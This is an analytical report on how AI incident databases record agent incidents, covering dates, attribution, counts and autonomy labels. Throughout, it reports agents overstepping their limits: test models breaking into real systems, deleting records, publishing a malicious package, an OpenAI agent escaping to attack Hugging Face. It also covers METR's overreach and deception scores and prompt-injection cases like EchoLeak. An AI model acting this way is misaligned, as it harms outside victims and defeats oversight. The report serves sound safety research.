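| Interval | Using the AIID's date | Using Anthropic's account, for the earliest incidents |
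|---|---|---|
| Action to discovery by Anthropic | −6 days | 85 to 114 days |
| Action to notification of the victims | −3 days | 88 to 117 days |
| Action to public disclosure | 0 days | 91 to 120 days |

A gap of zero days between the incident date and the first news report is a more dangerous error than a negative gap, because it looks plausible, while anyone who gets a negative number will realise that something is wrong. An analyst who got zero for these break-ins would conclude that the public heard about them on the day they happened, when for the earliest ones it took at least three months.

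The date also obscures the order of events. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents came 10 to 14 weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's disclosure of that attack led Anthropic to find them. But the AIID dates the attack to 11 July and Anthropic's incidents to about three weeks later, so a reader who sorts by incident date could easily conclude that Anthropic had failed to learn from a competitor's accident.

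Anthropic's report doesn't date each incident, so the AIID's editors may not have broken their own rules on fallback dates. The dates on the AIID's pages include a day, so an editor who knew only "April" would have had to choose a day. But no note next to the date identifies it as a fallback.

New sources don't seem to have prompted a correction either. An earlier version of the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page shows incidents 1627 and 1628 with four reports each. By 24 November, each had 16, but their dates and descriptions hadn't changed.

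### One field with several meanings

Incident 1263 has a similar problem. It concerns GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group, reportedly linked to the Chinese state, that used the coding agent Claude Code for espionage. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 13 November 2025. According to its description, the group attacked roughly 30 targets before the activity was "detected and blocked". That can't all have happened on 13 November, which is probably the date of disclosure. A reader who takes the date literally would infer that Anthropic caught the campaign within a day. The description doesn't date the first intrusion or the detection, so the delay between them can't be estimated from the record.

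Other records on the same page use other conventions:

| Incident | Incident date | What the date seems to mark | What the description adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1263, espionage with Claude Code | 13 November 2025 | Disclosure | Detection came earlier, on an unstated date |
| 1054, several kinds of misuse of Claude | 23 April 2025 | Disclosure | Anthropic detected all the cases in March |
| 968, a network spreading Russian disinformation through chatbots | 24 February 2022 | The start of the network | A French government agency identified the network in February 2024 |

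The date for incident 1054 is 23 to 53 days after Anthropic detected the misuse. The date for incident 968 is too early. The disinformation network started work in February 2022, but ChatGPT, one of the chatbots that repeated its claims, didn't come out until that November. Anyone using the incident date to measure how long AI systems had been spreading these claims would overestimate by at least nine months.

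An average delay calculated from such dates would be meaningless, because some errors make the delay look longer and others make it look shorter. The easiest fix is to label each date "action", "discovery" or "disclosure". Editors already know which kind of date they chose, so this would take no extra research. Official reporting forms with a separate detection date provide more information, but the labels would at least let researchers exclude dates that can't be used to measure a delay.

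The AIID sometimes gives the missing dates in an incident's written description. The description of incident 1633, which covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), opens with "Beginning July 26, 2026". During those tests, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI detected and contained the activity, and the reference number of its report includes the date 28 July. If that is when AISI opened the case, the delay was about two days.

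### Who noticed, and what set them looking

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that has compared the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, thinks the question most likely to matter after an incident is "Who knew, and when?" In one case, Hugging Face, the victim, noticed first. According to the firm, OpenAI took about a week after the agent's escape to work out that its own tests were responsible, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

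The reverse was true of Anthropic's three incidents. Anthropic reports that the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the activity. The police in Philadelphia hadn't noticed anything either. In these cases the public depends on the operator to look for incidents and report what it finds.

Automated systems can detect an incident before the operator knows about it. In incident 1628, the model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry for the Python programming language. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, which could reasonably count as the time to detection. But Anthropic didn't know what its model had done until 24 July. A database with a single detection date could record only one of these, and the choice would determine whether monitoring appeared to have succeeded or failed.

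It took Anthropic even longer to find a fourth break-in, which the AIID lists as incident 1685. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outside system in January 2026. The July review missed it because the automated search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The break-in therefore went undiscovered for roughly six to eight months, and it might have taken longer to find without the outside investigation. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September.

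All four delays come from a company that searched for incidents and published what it found. A company that never reviews its transcripts has no late discoveries to report. Long delays in the record can therefore indicate a thorough search, and ranking companies by average time to detection would penalize those that searched furthest back.

### When the explanation changes too

Anthropic's account of the causes also changed over time. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' values or judgement. Someone had misconfigured the tests so that they had internet access, the models were told there was none, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

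By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' own reasoning was a large part of the problem. It said they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also conceded that its earlier claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied only on Claude's own statements. The misconfiguration was still a necessary condition, but a company that read only the July account might fix its test network without addressing the models' reasoning.

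The AIID's descriptions still follow the July version. The description of incident 1629 ends with the model stopping once it recognised that its target was real. That is accurate, but when Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by luck. The description of incident 1627 mentions stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. Anthropic's September summary adds that the model deleted records, which is a different and arguably worse harm.

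METR's investigation could change the explanation again. Any field that records causes would need a date and a source for each finding, so readers can tell an early guess from a later conclusion.

### Doubt in titles and tags

In all the cases so far, somebody eventually established whose agent it was. For other incidents, attribution remains uncertain, and the AIID's editors express the uncertainty in several ways:

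| Incident | Wording | What is in doubt | Where the doubt appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1373 | "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" | Who ran the agent | A deployer tag |
| 1710 | "Appearing to Originate from OpenAI" | Whose agent it was | The title |
| 1779 | "OpenAI-Linked" and "May Have Contributed" | Whose agents they were, and whether they caused the harm | The title |

In Incident 1373, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun allegedly published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, after the project closed a code change the agent had proposed. The record has six reports, but its tags don't identify the person who ran the agent. The AI Incident Database's page lists "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" as one deployer and MJ Rathbun, which is also among the implicated systems, as another, so the agent is recorded as having deployed itself. A program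 that counted incidents with a named deployer would include this one, even though nobody knows who deployed the agent.

The "unknown" tag is also specific to this incident. The espionage record lists "Unknown Chinese state-sponsored entity" among its deployers, and incident 1680 has "Unknown Actor" in its title. Someone searching for every case with an unidentified operator would have to guess the wording each time. A shared tag for unidentified operators would record something important about agents, which can keep acting under an invented name while the person responsible stays hidden.

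In incident 1710, an agent reportedly tried to hack the civil rights website of the US Department of Education. In the incident's title, "reportedly" expresses doubt about whether the attempt happened as described, and "appearing to originate from OpenAI" expresses doubt about whose agent it was. Neither phrase gives the basis for the attribution, which could be an internet address, a message the agent left or the department's own opinion. These would deserve very different levels of trust.

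Incident 1779 concerns a partial outage of a data service run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The title suggests that the outage happened, but the editors doubt whether the agents were OpenAI's and whether they contributed to it. The Wikimedia Foundation nevertheless has the same harmed-party tag as Hugging Face, whose attacker confessed. An analyst counting the organisations that agents have harmed would therefore give the two cases equal weight.

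Existing taxonomies could record part of this. An annotator using CSETv1 could answer "maybe" to whether the technology had a clear link to the harm, which fits the Wikimedia case. None of the three taxonomies has a comparable field for whose agent was involved.

The words "alleged" and "reportedly" do not reliably indicate how certain the facts of an incident are. The AI Incident Database's record pages put "Alleged" before the parties' names even in incident 1074, which concerns false citations in a court case, although Anthropic's lawyers acknowledged that Claude had produced the errors. The title of the Philadelphia record still includes "reportedly", even though Anthropic and the police agree on what happened. The title of incident 1828, about agents run by a safety-testing firm, has no such word.

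An incident's title and tags can also be inconsistent. In the AI Incident Database, the title of incident 1731 attributes an attempt to hack Canada's federal archives to "AI Agents" without naming a company, but the tags include "OpenAI AI agents" among the implicated systems. A program that reads the tags will count the incident against OpenAI, even though a person who reads only the title will think the source is unknown.

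A graded field that records the basis for the attribution could fix much of this. The AIID's editors could record that the operator admitted it, an investigator or victim asserted it, someone inferred it from technical traces, or nobody knows. Two editors would usually choose the same option because each is a fact about the sources. A percentage or a scale from "weak" to "strong" would be a mistake because it would look like a ruling, and the editors don't rule on allegations.

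The field would also need a date, because attribution can change quickly. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and until then the right entry would have been "unknown".

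## Counts of agent incidents and what they can show

On 28 November 2026, the AI Incident Database's page for the tag "AI agent systems" listed 73 different incidents. In April, the tag was apparently called "Agentic AI system", and its page listed eight. All eight are among the 73, so the total grew about ninefold in seven months.

The true total is probably higher than 73, because the page shows at most two incidents per role for each related company, person or system and puts the rest behind a "More" link. An incident might not appear at all if it shares all its tags, such as "OpenAI" and "software developers", with several others.

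### What the 73 incidents are

The sorting below relies mainly on the incidents' titles. An incident counts as misuse if somebody used an agent for an attack or another harmful purpose, or tricked it into serving one. If there was no misuse and the agent's own actions didn't cause the harm or near harm, the agent counts as only loosely involved. All the other incidents are errors or overreach by the agent, either in ordinary use or during a test, training or a developer's research.

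| Kind of incident | Added before May 2026 (up to 1470) | May to July (1471–1618) | August to November (1619–1846) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error or overreach in ordinary use | 8 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Error or overreach in a test, training or research | 0 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Error or overreach, setting unclear | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Misuse by an attacker or other person | 2 | 3 | 18 | 23 |
| Agent only loosely involved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
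| Total | 10 | 8 | 55 | 73 |

Before May, the list consisted mostly of cases like the Replit and PocketOS deletions, in which an agent harmed the people using it. Only 14 of the 63 incidents added since then are of that kind. Most of the 63 involved attackers or agents that AI companies or evaluators were running, so the increase is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary offices go wrong.

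In 10 of the 22 incidents from ordinary use, an agent deleted or tried to delete files, emails or a database. Others include an agent that made an unauthorised purchase for $31.43 and one that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. None of the titles describes anything like the wholesaler's six weeks of wrong discounts.

At least 13 of the 17 incidents from tests, training and research involve OpenAI or Anthropic systems. The count can't show whether this is because the two companies' agents misbehave more often, or because the companies run more tests or disclose more of what they find.

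Some of the sorting is debatable. The titles or tags connect eight of the nine unclear cases to OpenAI and the ninth to Tencent. In one of the nine, agents tried to hack Canada's federal archives while looking up historical divorce records, which could have been a training task or a customer's request. If all nine came from training or research, that group would have 26 cases, more than misuse. Two of the misuse cases involve a cybersecurity firm and a security researcher, and it's unclear from the titles whether the people or their agents chose the targets.

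The two cases that only loosely involve agents arguably don't belong on the list. One concerns Meta's AI-assisted layoffs, which allegedly fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave. The other concerns hidden characters that Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly used to classify how customers routed their requests, which seems to have been a design decision by the company rather than an action by the agent.

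### Eleven, eight or seven

The AIID's editor also sorts new incidents by theme in a quarterly roundup. In the August 2026 edition, Atherton covered the 148 incidents added from May to July and placed 11 of them under "Agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse". The agent tag covers eight incidents in the same range, and only seven are on both lists. These are the mismatches:

| Incident | Roundup's agentic group | Agent tag | Was an agent acting? |
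|---|---|---|---|
| 1497: hidden instructions in a Brazilian labour-court petition, meant to manipulate a system called Galileu | Yes | No | Unclear |
| 1510: a Meta support bot that reportedly enabled takeovers of Instagram accounts | Yes | No | Probably, if the bot could change account details itself |
| 1534: phishing websites that a group allegedly made with Google's Gemini | Yes | No | Probably not, if people put the sites online |
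| 1587: an AI-assisted threat report that allegedly led to the blocking of a company's web domains | Yes | No | Probably not |
| 1584: Meta's AI-assisted layoffs | No | Yes | Doubtful |

Most of these aren't mistakes, because Atherton's group is deliberately broader than the tag and covers "AI-assisted systems" as well as agents. But a researcher who used the group would report 38% more agent incidents than one who used the tag, even though both could cite the AIID as their source.

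A broader definition of an agent would change the count far more. Atherton put 18 incidents in a separate group for robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical systems. Robotaxis make consequential decisions without anyone approving each one, so some readers would call them autonomous agents. Adding all 18 to the eight tagged incidents would more than triple the count.

The tag also seems to be missing from older records. Among incidents numbered up to 1470, the only ones with the tag in November were the eight from April and the last two the editors added that month, so there is no sign that anyone went back and tagged earlier cases. The Gemini command-line deletion, which the editors linked to the Replit case, isn't among the 73. Gaps like this make agent incidents look rarer in the earlier period than they were, which exaggerates the growth.

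### Why so many arrived at once

AIID incident numbers follow the order in which editors create records. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 and Atherton's next one give the number ranges for each period, so the tagged incidents can be compared with everything else the editors added:

| Period in which editors added the records | Incident numbers | New incidents | With the agent tag | Share |
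|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 1 | 1% |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 1 | 1% |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 6 | 6% |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 8 | 5% |
| August–28 November 2026 | 1619–1846 | 228 | 55 | 24% |

The last row stops at the highest-numbered incident with the tag. In the year to July 2026, the AIID added 466 incidents, of which 16 have the tag. It then added more than three times as many tagged incidents in four months.

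Incidents involving agents are still a minority of those recorded. Scams and impersonation were the largest group in the May–July roundup, with 27 incidents. "Malicious actors" is the largest risk domain in the full dataset behind the MIT tracker, and it consists mostly of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

Uneven tagging probably can't explain a jump from 5% to 24%, and editors very likely had more agent incidents to record. But the table groups incidents by when editors created the records, so it doesn't show when the agents acted. Only 56 of the 148 incidents added from May to July have an incident date in those months. Three of the eight with the agent tag are dated between February and April.

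Editors also collect incidents in batches. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, but 15 of the 148 incidents concern it. The AI Incident Database's roundup for February to April has a similar cluster from Croatia, with four consecutive records on manipulated videos from 2023 and 2024. Atherton warns that such concentrations "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred".

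The same thing seems to have happened with agents. All nine incidents from 1668 to 1676 have the agent tag, although they range from a break-in at Thailand's finance ministry to a personal assistant that sent an email without approval. If each new record had an independent 24% chance of involving an agent, the chance that any given nine in a row would all involve one is about one in 380,000. An editor was much more likely working through a list of agent cases.

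Companies add to the bunching by disclosing several incidents together. Incidents 1627, 1628 and 1629 come from one Anthropic report. OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents in late September, according to *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). Seven of the 11 incidents numbered 1797 to 1807 involve agents attributed or linked to OpenAI, which suggests either a shared source or another editorial pass.

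Many more incidents could follow. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were examining tens of thousands of episodes, most of which aren't known to have caused real-world harm. *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* (Linford, 2026) summarises a Guardian report that OpenAI's review of its agents' unauthorised access covers 50 petabytes of data and costs over $500,000 a day.

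Most of those episodes would probably fail the AIID's test for harm or near harm. But if 1% of 20,000 episodes qualified and each got its own record, the AIID would gain 200 agent incidents, nearly three times as many as it has now. The count would jump in the month the companies published them, even if the agents had acted a year earlier.

### One record, 53 instances

An incident in the AIID can be a single mistake or a long series of them. Incident 1799 covers 53 instances in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites. Incident 1766 covers attacks on more than 100 company websites, and incident 1734 covers internal images that coding agents exposed from hundreds of organisations. By contrast, the AIID has a separate record for each of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

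It makes sense to record the three break-ins separately, since they had different victims and involved different models, and to group the 53 instances in one record, since 53 nearly identical records would make the others hard to find. But if the editors had given each of the 53 instances its own record, the total would be 125 instead of 73, even though the agents' actions would be the same.

A single record can also cover several events. Incident 1828 concerns tests by the firm Trajectory Labs, whose agents tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, describes three separate events in late October, which an editor could reasonably have recorded as one incident or three.

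This limits comparisons between companies as well as over time. A company whose disclosure describes each event separately is likely to have more records than one that describes a pattern of behaviour. A ranking of developers by number of incidents would therefore partly reflect how they write their reports.

### From a count to a rate

The records can establish minimum counts. If their basic facts are right, agents have caused harm or near harm during tests, training or research at least 17 times, and people have misused agents in at least about 20 cases. A company deciding whether to isolate its test network can act on these counts without knowing how common such incidents are.

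Determining whether agents are becoming safer requires a rate, the number of incidents divided by some measure of how much agents are used. In aviation, for example, one such rate is deaths per passenger mile. For agents, the denominator could be the number running, the tasks they attempt or the actions they take, but nobody knows any of these figures worldwide.

Without a figure for agents' total workload, the counts can't show whether incidents per task rose or fell. The AIID added about 2.7 tagged incidents a month from May to July and about 14 a month from August to late November, roughly a fivefold increase. If agents' workload had doubled over the same period, the recorded rate per task would have risen to about two and a half times its earlier level. If the workload had grown tenfold, the rate would have halved. These estimates also assume that editors found the same proportion of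 incidents in both periods, which the batches and disclosures make unlikely.

The OECD uses all AI news as a denominator. On the website of its incident monitor, AIM, it notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of that news. The OECD's February 2026 trends paper also uses proportions. Of its 14 themes, which include cyberattacks, privacy and child safety, some took up a growing share of coverage, some took up a shrinking share, and the rest drew coverage intermittently.

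Shares correct for the general growth in AI news, which raw counts don't. But shares measure attention, so they can fall while harm rises. If reports of agent incidents doubled while all AI news tripled, the agents' share would drop by a third. A theme's share can also fall because another theme gets more coverage that month. The paper is also too early to cover the recent wave of agent incidents, since only four of the AIID's 73 were in the database by the end of January.

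AI companies have better denominators for calculating incident rates. Anthropic had three break-ins in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, or about one in 47,000. Measured against the roughly 481 million transcripts it later searched, its four known break-ins come to about one in 120 million. The second rate is around 2,500 times lower, mainly because the larger set includes a lot of activity in which a break-in was never likely.

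Neither figure applies to an agent that edits supplier records, and both depend on how well the searches worked. They are still more informative than the total of 73, because another company could run the same kind of test and compare its results. The AIID could make such comparisons easier by recording how many runs a company searched and what the agents were doing in them, whenever the company discloses this.

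## Catalogues built only for agent incidents

General incident databases need fields that suit both a deepfake scam and a deleted database. Several groups have built catalogues only for agent incidents, so that every record can include details such as how independently the agent was acting. One of these, the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), held 487 records on 5 September 2026, when its creators froze it for analysis. The records cover events disclosed since 2022.

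### From 602 candidates to 487 records

*The Agent Incident Registry* describes a search for AIR entries across 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, press reports and court records. The search found 602 candidates. Comparing identifiers, quotations, dates and titles revealed 115 duplicates, which were merged into other records.

Every AIR record needs a source the team has retrieved and a word-for-word quoted sentence confirming the event. The team set aside 52 leads that failed this test. The rule makes records easy to check, although a quotation proves only that somebody made the claim. Thirty records rely on secondary reports, and the team marks them as medium confidence.

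AIR includes security flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them, most of which the AIID would treat as issues. It leaves out deepfakes, studies of bias and chatbots that only produce bad text. AIR gives a campaign with many victims one record, so its totals don't show how many victims there were, just as the AIID's totals don't reflect the 53 leaked-image instances it has in a single record.

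### Who acted, how it came out and how freely the agent worked

AIR separates several facts that other databases tend to combine. One field records the **causal role**. The agent itself acted in 380 records and was the target in 69, while a person acted on its output in 36. In the remaining two, someone only got the system to produce a response. The team marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records.

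Another field holds the **disclosure class**, which is the way the event became public:

| Disclosure class | Meaning | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Somebody observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | Something went wrong without an adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | Somebody reported a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 (1%) |
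| Research demonstration | Researchers showed that a failure was possible | 86 | 3 (3%) |

AIR records realised harm in a separate field because an incident's class doesn't determine whether harm occurred. An attack in the wild can fail, for example, while in one research demonstration attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who hadn't consented, which AIR counts as realised harm.

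The **autonomy level** has four values, and AIR's creators explain three of them with cases that were hard to classify:

- **Assistant:** In the case known as EchoLeak, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything in it. However, Copilot retrieved the email only during a session that the user had started, and it had no continuing task of its own.
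- **Approval-gated copilot:** A consequential action or a connection to a tool needs explicit confirmation.
- **Semi-autonomous:** Replit's agent didn't need approval for each command, but it was working on a task its user had delegated.
- **Fully autonomous:** The Remoteli bot ran in a continuous loop, choosing and publishing posts in response to text it monitored, and no person checked them first.

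EchoLeak also shows why the fields need to be separate. AIR records it as a demonstration because no source documents harm to a customer, even though the paper AIR cites describes it as a "real-world" exploit.

AIR labels the independence an agent showed in the event, regardless of what its vendor advertises. This is better than using the OECD framework's maximum level. The wholesaler's agent would probably be labelled fully autonomous, because it processed invoices as they arrived and nobody approved its edits.

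But the rule takes the highest level shown during the event, which may differ from the level at the harmful step. Suppose an agent searches a company's files freely, then asks permission to delete the wrong folder, and an employee approves. AIR's rule points to "semi-autonomous", although a person approved the deletion.

### What the 24% measures

*The Agent Incident Registry* bases its main results on the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

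That percentage depends more on where the team looked than on how dangerous agents are. One security research site, embracethered.com, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site, the share of records with realised harm rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%. If another researcher started publishing a flaw every day, the share would fall even if agents were no safer.

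The ordinary margin of error, which treats records as independent, is 20% to 29%. In AIR, resampling whole websites instead of single records widened the range to between 15% and 38%. Neither range accounts for undisclosed incidents.

The 92 safety failures are closer to an ordinary business's concerns, because no attacker was involved and 87 of them caused actual harm. But AIR also covers machines such as self-driving vehicles and, judging by its published counts, 44 of the 92 involve physical systems that don't use generative AI. In another ten, the AI system didn't itself act. That leaves 38 failures by generative agents, 34 of which caused actual harm.

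Researchers have a reason to publish a flaw before anyone gets hurt, but few people write about an agent's harmless mistake. Failures therefore rarely enter this class unless they cause harm, so the share with realised harm (34 of 38) can't be read as the chance that an agent's mistake does damage.

The cases are still useful to people who design tests. AIR compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. Every InjecAgent test involves an attacker, so a company that relied on it alone would never test for a failure like Replit's. Test designers can identify this gap if they know that such failures happen, even if they don't know how often.

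### Does harm rise with autonomy?

AIR's most striking figures concern autonomy. In the main population, the share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. The table splits each level by disclosure class and gives the number of records with realised harm out of the total:

| Autonomy level | In the wild | Safety failure | Responsible disclosure | Research demonstration | All |
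|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 57 | 0 of 19 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Approval-gated copilot | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 24 of 35 | 16 of 17 | 0 of 74 | 0 of 43 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 17 of 17 | 13 of 16 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 6 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Most of the difference comes from the mix of classes. Reported flaws and research demonstrations, which almost never involve realised harm, make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous records. The pattern is much less regular within a single class. Fully autonomous agents have the highest share of realised harm among in-the-wild records but the lowest among safety failures.

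Direct standardisation is a way to remove the effect of the mix. It gives every autonomy level the same imaginary mix of classes, here that of the full catalogue: 22.6% in the wild, 18.9% safety failures, 40.9% responsible disclosures and 17.7% research demonstrations. For each level, the analyst multiplies the share of realised harm in each class by that class's weight and adds up the results. For fully autonomous agents in the table above, the sum is:

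(17/17 × 22.6%) + (13/16 × 18.9%) + (1/20 × 40.9%) + (1/6 × 17.7%) ≈ 43%

AIR's creators did this with all 487 records, including those in which the agent didn't act or the system wasn't generative. Both versions give a similar picture:

| Autonomy level | Unadjusted, 336 records | Standardised, 336 records | Standardised, all 487 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 35% | 42% |
| Approval-gated copilot | 8% | 41% | 41% |
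| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 33% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 43% | 45% |

The steep rise has gone. Fully autonomous agents are still slightly ahead, but semi-autonomous agents now have the lowest share.

The standardised figures can change substantially with a single record, though. In the main population, the 41% for approval-gated copilots depends on one in-the-wild record and one safety failure. If the in-the-wild attack had done no harm, the figure would be 19%.

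They don't show that autonomy is harmless either. If agents that act alone do cause more damage, they will produce more safety failures and successful attacks, so a larger share of their records will fall into those classes. Standardising removes that difference along with the differences in what researchers choose to publish. AIR therefore warns that standardising is not a causal adjustment. Isolating the effect of autonomy would require running the same agent on the same tasks with and without approval, and counting the runs that went well too.

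### Required fields that stayed empty

According to its website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is meant to record what an agent "could touch, whether a safeguard existed and held", but the data mostly lacks this information. The field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records, and in 390 (80%) the sources don't state whether a control worked. The records also contain too little information to analyse the agent's authority, the size of any financial loss or whether the harm was reversible.

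A required field must be filled in, but the entry can be "unknown". Missing information in the sources may not explain every such gap. For example, SaaStr published that Replit's agent could reach the live database, so a curator could have recorded at least that much about the agent's access, unless the field's definition required something more specific.

AIR doesn't record **time to detection**. Its published coding table has no field for a detection date, and the form for new cases, Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* (2026), collects a source, an account of what happened and contact details. The disclosure class covers only how the public found out. AIR would therefore be no more useful than the AIID for establishing when Anthropic found the false police tip.

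AIR does better on the **causal chain**. It has separate fields for what triggered the event, who acted, what safeguards existed and what followed. An analyst could use them to find, for instance, every record in which an agent did harm without an attacker. The fields don't record the order of the steps or link each step to a company, so the contributions of Railway, PocketOS and Cursor to one deletion would still be hard to separate.

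The quality of the labels is also uncertain. One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. People tend to accept a plausible answer already on the page, so this check can catch plain errors but can't show whether two people would label a case the same way. AIR acknowledges this and reports no agreement figures.

They also disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells products for securing agents. Anaconda (2026) announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the security company whose website hosts the catalogue. A company that sells agent security benefits if customers think agents are dangerous, and here its staff decide what counts as an agent incident. Outsiders can use the quotations to check individual records, but they will find it harder to check for cases the team never looked for.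 A planned process for handling corrections independently of the employer wasn't running when the team froze the data.

### METR's list: how hard an agent would be to catch

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and has a narrower subject, agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It contains 44 incidents:

- 18 come from METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it.
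- 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that a developer publishes about a model's tests and behaviour.
- Three come from an OpenAI blog post.
- Two come from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR's access gives it evidence that AIR lacks, including full transcripts of its own tests. But its list is incomplete even for those tests, because METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated and included only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. The list also seems to grow slowly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same total of 44 after the break-in.

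Each incident has two scores, **overreach** and **deception**. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a test environment. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user. Both scores have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task to resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down.

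A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. Placement is based on how hard the action would have been for a human in cases of overreach, and on how hard it would have been to discover reliably in cases of deception. Seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's own system card, so an independent grader would be preferable for those.

Deception scores measure detectability, which is different from time to detection. METR found that none of its 44 agents effectively disabled monitors or erased logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could catch them all "if applied". Anthropic didn't meet that condition with its January 2026 break-in, which it found late because a search had skipped some transcripts. Nothing in its account suggests that the model had hidden them.

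Recording the delay and the deception score together would be useful. A long delay with a high score would suggest that the agent hid what it had done, while a long delay with a low score would suggest that nobody looked. The wholesaler's six-week delay is an example of the latter, but METR's list would exclude that case because misreading an invoice isn't a deliberate act against the user.

### Adding labels to the existing databases

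Researchers can also label incidents by autonomy without building a catalogue. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched the AIID and AIAAIC as they stood on 17 June 2026 and selected 695 incidents in which an agent failed the people using or encountering it. They define "agent" broadly, counting chatbots and voice assistants as low-autonomy agents, which is largely why they found so many more incidents than the AIID's tag covers.

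One catalogue uses only two autonomy levels because news reports rarely give enough detail for finer distinctions. Autonomy is low if a person takes part in each of the agent's contributions and high if the agent leads. Two researchers independently labelled 139 of the incidents, and their agreement on autonomy was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. AIR uses four levels but has no such test of agreement.

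On the simpler scale, "high" covers both an agent whose user approves a plan in advance and one whose user only sees a summary afterwards. An approval-gated copilot in AIR could also count as high autonomy under this scheme, so it isn't safe to merge the two sets of labels.

Incidents differ even when autonomy is divided into only two levels. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which a problem was visible but there was no real chance to stop it, as in the PocketOS deletion, and 54 of these involved high autonomy. They also found 54 incidents in which people came to depend on an AI system in an unhealthy way, but only five of those involved high autonomy. This difference suggests that people need different protections at different levels of autonomy, though the counts don't measure how common either problem is.

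Wang and colleagues would like databases to record how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. Counting actions is an attractive alternative to arguing about levels of autonomy. If an agent ran 200 commands after its user approved a plan, the database would record 200. But an outsider would usually need the agent's logs to count them.

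A legal scholar used a similar approach for *The Law of Stop* (2026), labelling 1,400 AIID incidents from a May 2026 copy of the database. The first step was to decide whether the AI system was central or incidental to the harm, a distinction that would help with loosely related cases such as Meta's layoffs.

Projects like these are quick to start and let researchers choose labels that suit their question, but they also go out of date quickly. The AIID added 55 of its 73 tagged agent incidents after July, too late for either study to include them.

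### Separate catalogues or extra fields?

The best argument for a separate catalogue is that it can hold material the general databases exclude. More than half of AIR's records are reported flaws or research demonstrations, and many of METR's incidents are tests that harmed nobody outside. Security teams can learn from both. A small specialist team can also apply detailed definitions more easily than editors who handle every kind of AI harm.

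Separate catalogues also multiply records of the same event. The Replit deletion has records in the AIID, AIR and the OECD's monitor. Wang and colleagues also cite an AIAAIC entry on it, titled "AI coding assistant deletes company database", which a search for "Replit" in titles would miss. Enkrypt AI describes AIR as "CVE for agent incidents", after the shared identifiers for software flaws. AIR's numbers would solve the problem if the other databases adopted them, but those databases have little reason to rely on a system controlled by a security vendor. On AIR's website, Enkrypt AI promises an open licence but also tells people to contact it before reusing the data.

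Each new catalogue also has its own definition of an agent. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, another security company, counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker, about twice AIR's 92. Without a common list of events, it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from definitions and how much from searching different sources.

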